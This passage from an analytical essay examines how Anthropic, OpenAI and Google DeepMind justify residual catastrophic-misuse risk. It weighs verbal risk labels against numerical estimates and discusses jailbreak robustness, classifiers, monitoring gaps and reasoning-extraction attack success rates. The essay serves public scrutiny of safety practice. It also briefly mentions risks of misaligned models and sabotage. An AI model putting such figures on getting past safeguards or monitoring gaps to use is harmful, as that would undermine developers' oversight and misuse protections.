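| Limit | Small groups must not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe | A maximum increase |

Anthropic supports its rating with evidence for several rows. But two careful readers could accept all of that evidence and still reach estimates that differ a hundredfold, because the report gives little information about how many people attempt attacks and how often they succeed. Anthropic cites Righetti's analysis, which estimates both, as a sign that AI could materially increase the risk, but it does not use those estimates, or its own, to calculate the risk.

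In the report, Anthropic applies "very low" both to the risk its models add to that from other developers' models and to the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The industry-wide rating prevents a company from excusing its own risk by pointing to its rivals, but it describes a hypothetical industry, since some developers publish their model weights and have no such safeguards.

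### Novel weapons and the August changes

In its February report, Anthropic argues that the risk from weapons unlike any that exist is low mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give substantial help to a well-resourced team, or enough help for a novice to succeed. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures each, and Anthropic would treat an average of 1.8 or more as evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability. Other tests suggested greater ability. The model scored 0.603 on questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for human experts. Red-teamers found that it made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce new ideas.

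Anthropic rated this risk "low, but with substantial uncertainty", although it considered the necessary chain of events highly unlikely. It had no detailed account of which kinds of help would matter most, so it could not be sure it had chosen the right tests. It had not extended its classifiers to every relevant use, partly because that could block beneficial research. It had removed some dangerous material from the training data, the kind of early design choice the York researchers favour, but a capable attacker who stole the weights could plausibly undo this by training the model further.

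Anthropic recommended that AI developers make a much stronger argument if a model could "significantly help" such teams. They would have to argue that even well-staffed attackers were unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, and its weights would probably need protection close to RAND's SL4. Anthropic revised this threshold in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the new version applies to models able to "functionally substitute" for experts who are in short supply. Anthropic concedes in the report that its models might already help the attackers in question significantly, but concludes that they fall short of the new threshold.

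By that admission, the models might well have crossed the old threshold. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a good search tool also helps scientists significantly, and a threshold that almost any useful model crosses does not separate the dangerous models from the rest. But between the two reports, the threshold became harder to cross while the models became more capable, so the conclusion that they remain below it does not show that the risk stayed the same.

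The August report revised the February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" because of the classifier gap on the contractor platforms. This revision is a rare indication of what one step on the scale means, but readers still can't tell whether a step means twice the risk or ten times the risk.

Another difficulty with labels is that they can combine the size of a risk with confidence in the argument about it. In the report's section on misaligned models, Anthropic also raised its rating from "very low" to "low", while saying its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that the company did this to reflect uncertainty, and that a review by one of Anthropic's own models described senior staff as divided over the decision. With a number and a range, Anthropic could have kept its central estimate and widened the range.

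### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI once relied on inability too. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* says the company's evaluations had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI could no longer make that argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it classified as having Critical cyber capability when it released the model in September 2026.

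The public argument for Astra relies on its strengthened protections and on reserving the most powerful cyber capabilities for a few trusted testers. Restricting access is a strong safeguard if other users cannot get the same capabilities from their version. That depends on how well the model's refusals and classifiers withstand attack, so developers still need to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them.

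OpenAI decides internally whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its leaders, overseen by a committee of the board, approve or reject the recommendations that follow the internal Safeguards Report. The standard, "sufficiently minimize", has no numerical limit, so outsiders cannot reproduce the decision by calculation.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that about two weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI admitted that its safety rulebook was outdated and said it was rewriting it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, also notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers need to know which definition the company used to assess its claim that residual risk is acceptable.

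In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections across a model's whole life as defence in depth: alignment training, sandboxing (running a model in a closed computing environment), safeguards that block outputs or actions, and monitoring. Sandboxing mainly contains a model that misbehaves during research, so protection against a malicious customer depends mostly on the other measures. Their combined protection depends on how often they miss the same request, which readers cannot determine from a list of layers.

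EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. The unmonitored uses matter a great deal for misuse, because attackers look for them. The Chinese outlet IT之家 describes a new "Control Room" that can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. This shows that OpenAI can act quickly inside the company, but not how soon it would detect a customer's jailbreak or whether it would restrict a commercial product.

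OpenAI publishes exact figures for some safeguards. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how often automated attacks extracted a model's hidden reasoning, which others could use to train a copy without safeguards. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, collecting 10,000 pieces of hidden reasoning would take about 18,500 attempts against the older model and 5 million against the newer one.

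This large improvement is useful evidence that OpenAI can strengthen a safeguard. It also means Astra went on sale with a defence that failed more than half the time in this test. OpenAI says it has now brought these protections closer to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity. But success rates for extracting reasoning don't measure how long a criminal would need to get help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's own tests may not include the methods that real attackers will invent.

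Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety outlines how a developer could argue that residual misuse risk is low. It does not apply this plan to a released Gemini model, so it contains no threshold or rating that a reader could test.

### Whether to publish numbers

One of the two main reasons developers give for keeping numbers out of their public arguments is to avoid false precision. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet confidently quantify the probability of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons or the expected damage. A figure such as 34.7 looks like a measurement even when its inputs are guesses. Ord and colleagues' doubts about very small risk estimates support this caution.

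The other reason is that details could help attackers. The February report leaves out one of its routes to harm, one of its risk mitigations and part of its evidence on jailbreaks "for public safety considerations". Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by AI models (2025) also lists commercial sensitivity as a reason for redacting information when publishing it would bring too little public benefit.

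Clymer and colleagues' defence of their toy model also answers the first reason, because leaving out the number does not remove the uncertainty. Someone who calls a risk "very low" must be assuming something about how many people might attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and the label hides those assumptions from anyone who might correct them. A wide range would show the uncertainty more honestly than a single figure or a word. Anthropic could say, for example, that by "very low" it means an added chance of catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. A reader who thought 1 in 1,000 was too high could then object to that figure.

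Even a rough numerical forecast can be checked against experience. Anthropic's forecast of one day in five to ten rested on judgement and came with caveats, but the February report found that the predicted public jailbreaks had not appeared. Outsiders cannot check the company's statement that it would "likely be able to quickly remediate" jailbreaks, because they do not know how long the repairs took.

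Anthropic also publishes numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In its planning trial, it treats a score 2.8 times the control group's as a sign that a model is dangerous. Claude Opus 4 reached 2.53 times, but the company applied its stricter protections anyway because other evidence did not rule out the danger. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so no model could reach the threshold if the control group scored above 36%. Critics could find this flaw only because Anthropic published the number, and it would be easy to correct.

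Developers have a better reason to withhold some numbers than others, because some would help attackers more. A list of the questions that get past a classifier would be directly useful to an attacker, while a limit on expected harm or an estimate of how many people attempt attacks would not. Repair times fall in between, because an attacker who knows that fixes take three weeks can plan around that delay. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing average repair times some months after making the repairs.

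Where secrecy is justified, outsiders can check the withheld parts in private. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it was shown five passages that are missing from the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tries to mark in the review where private evidence influenced its conclusions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redactions and external review, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of a Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not demanded one for the August report.

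Pressure to give numbers could also lead developers to disclose less. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's failures comes from reports that the company could have kept vaguer. thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, now welcomes how much new and sometimes alarming information they contain, on the assumption that the company is "not silently omitting the worst of it". Publishing an estimate with its inputs would make that assumption easier to test, because readers could notice when a failure described in the text changed none of the inputs and ask why.
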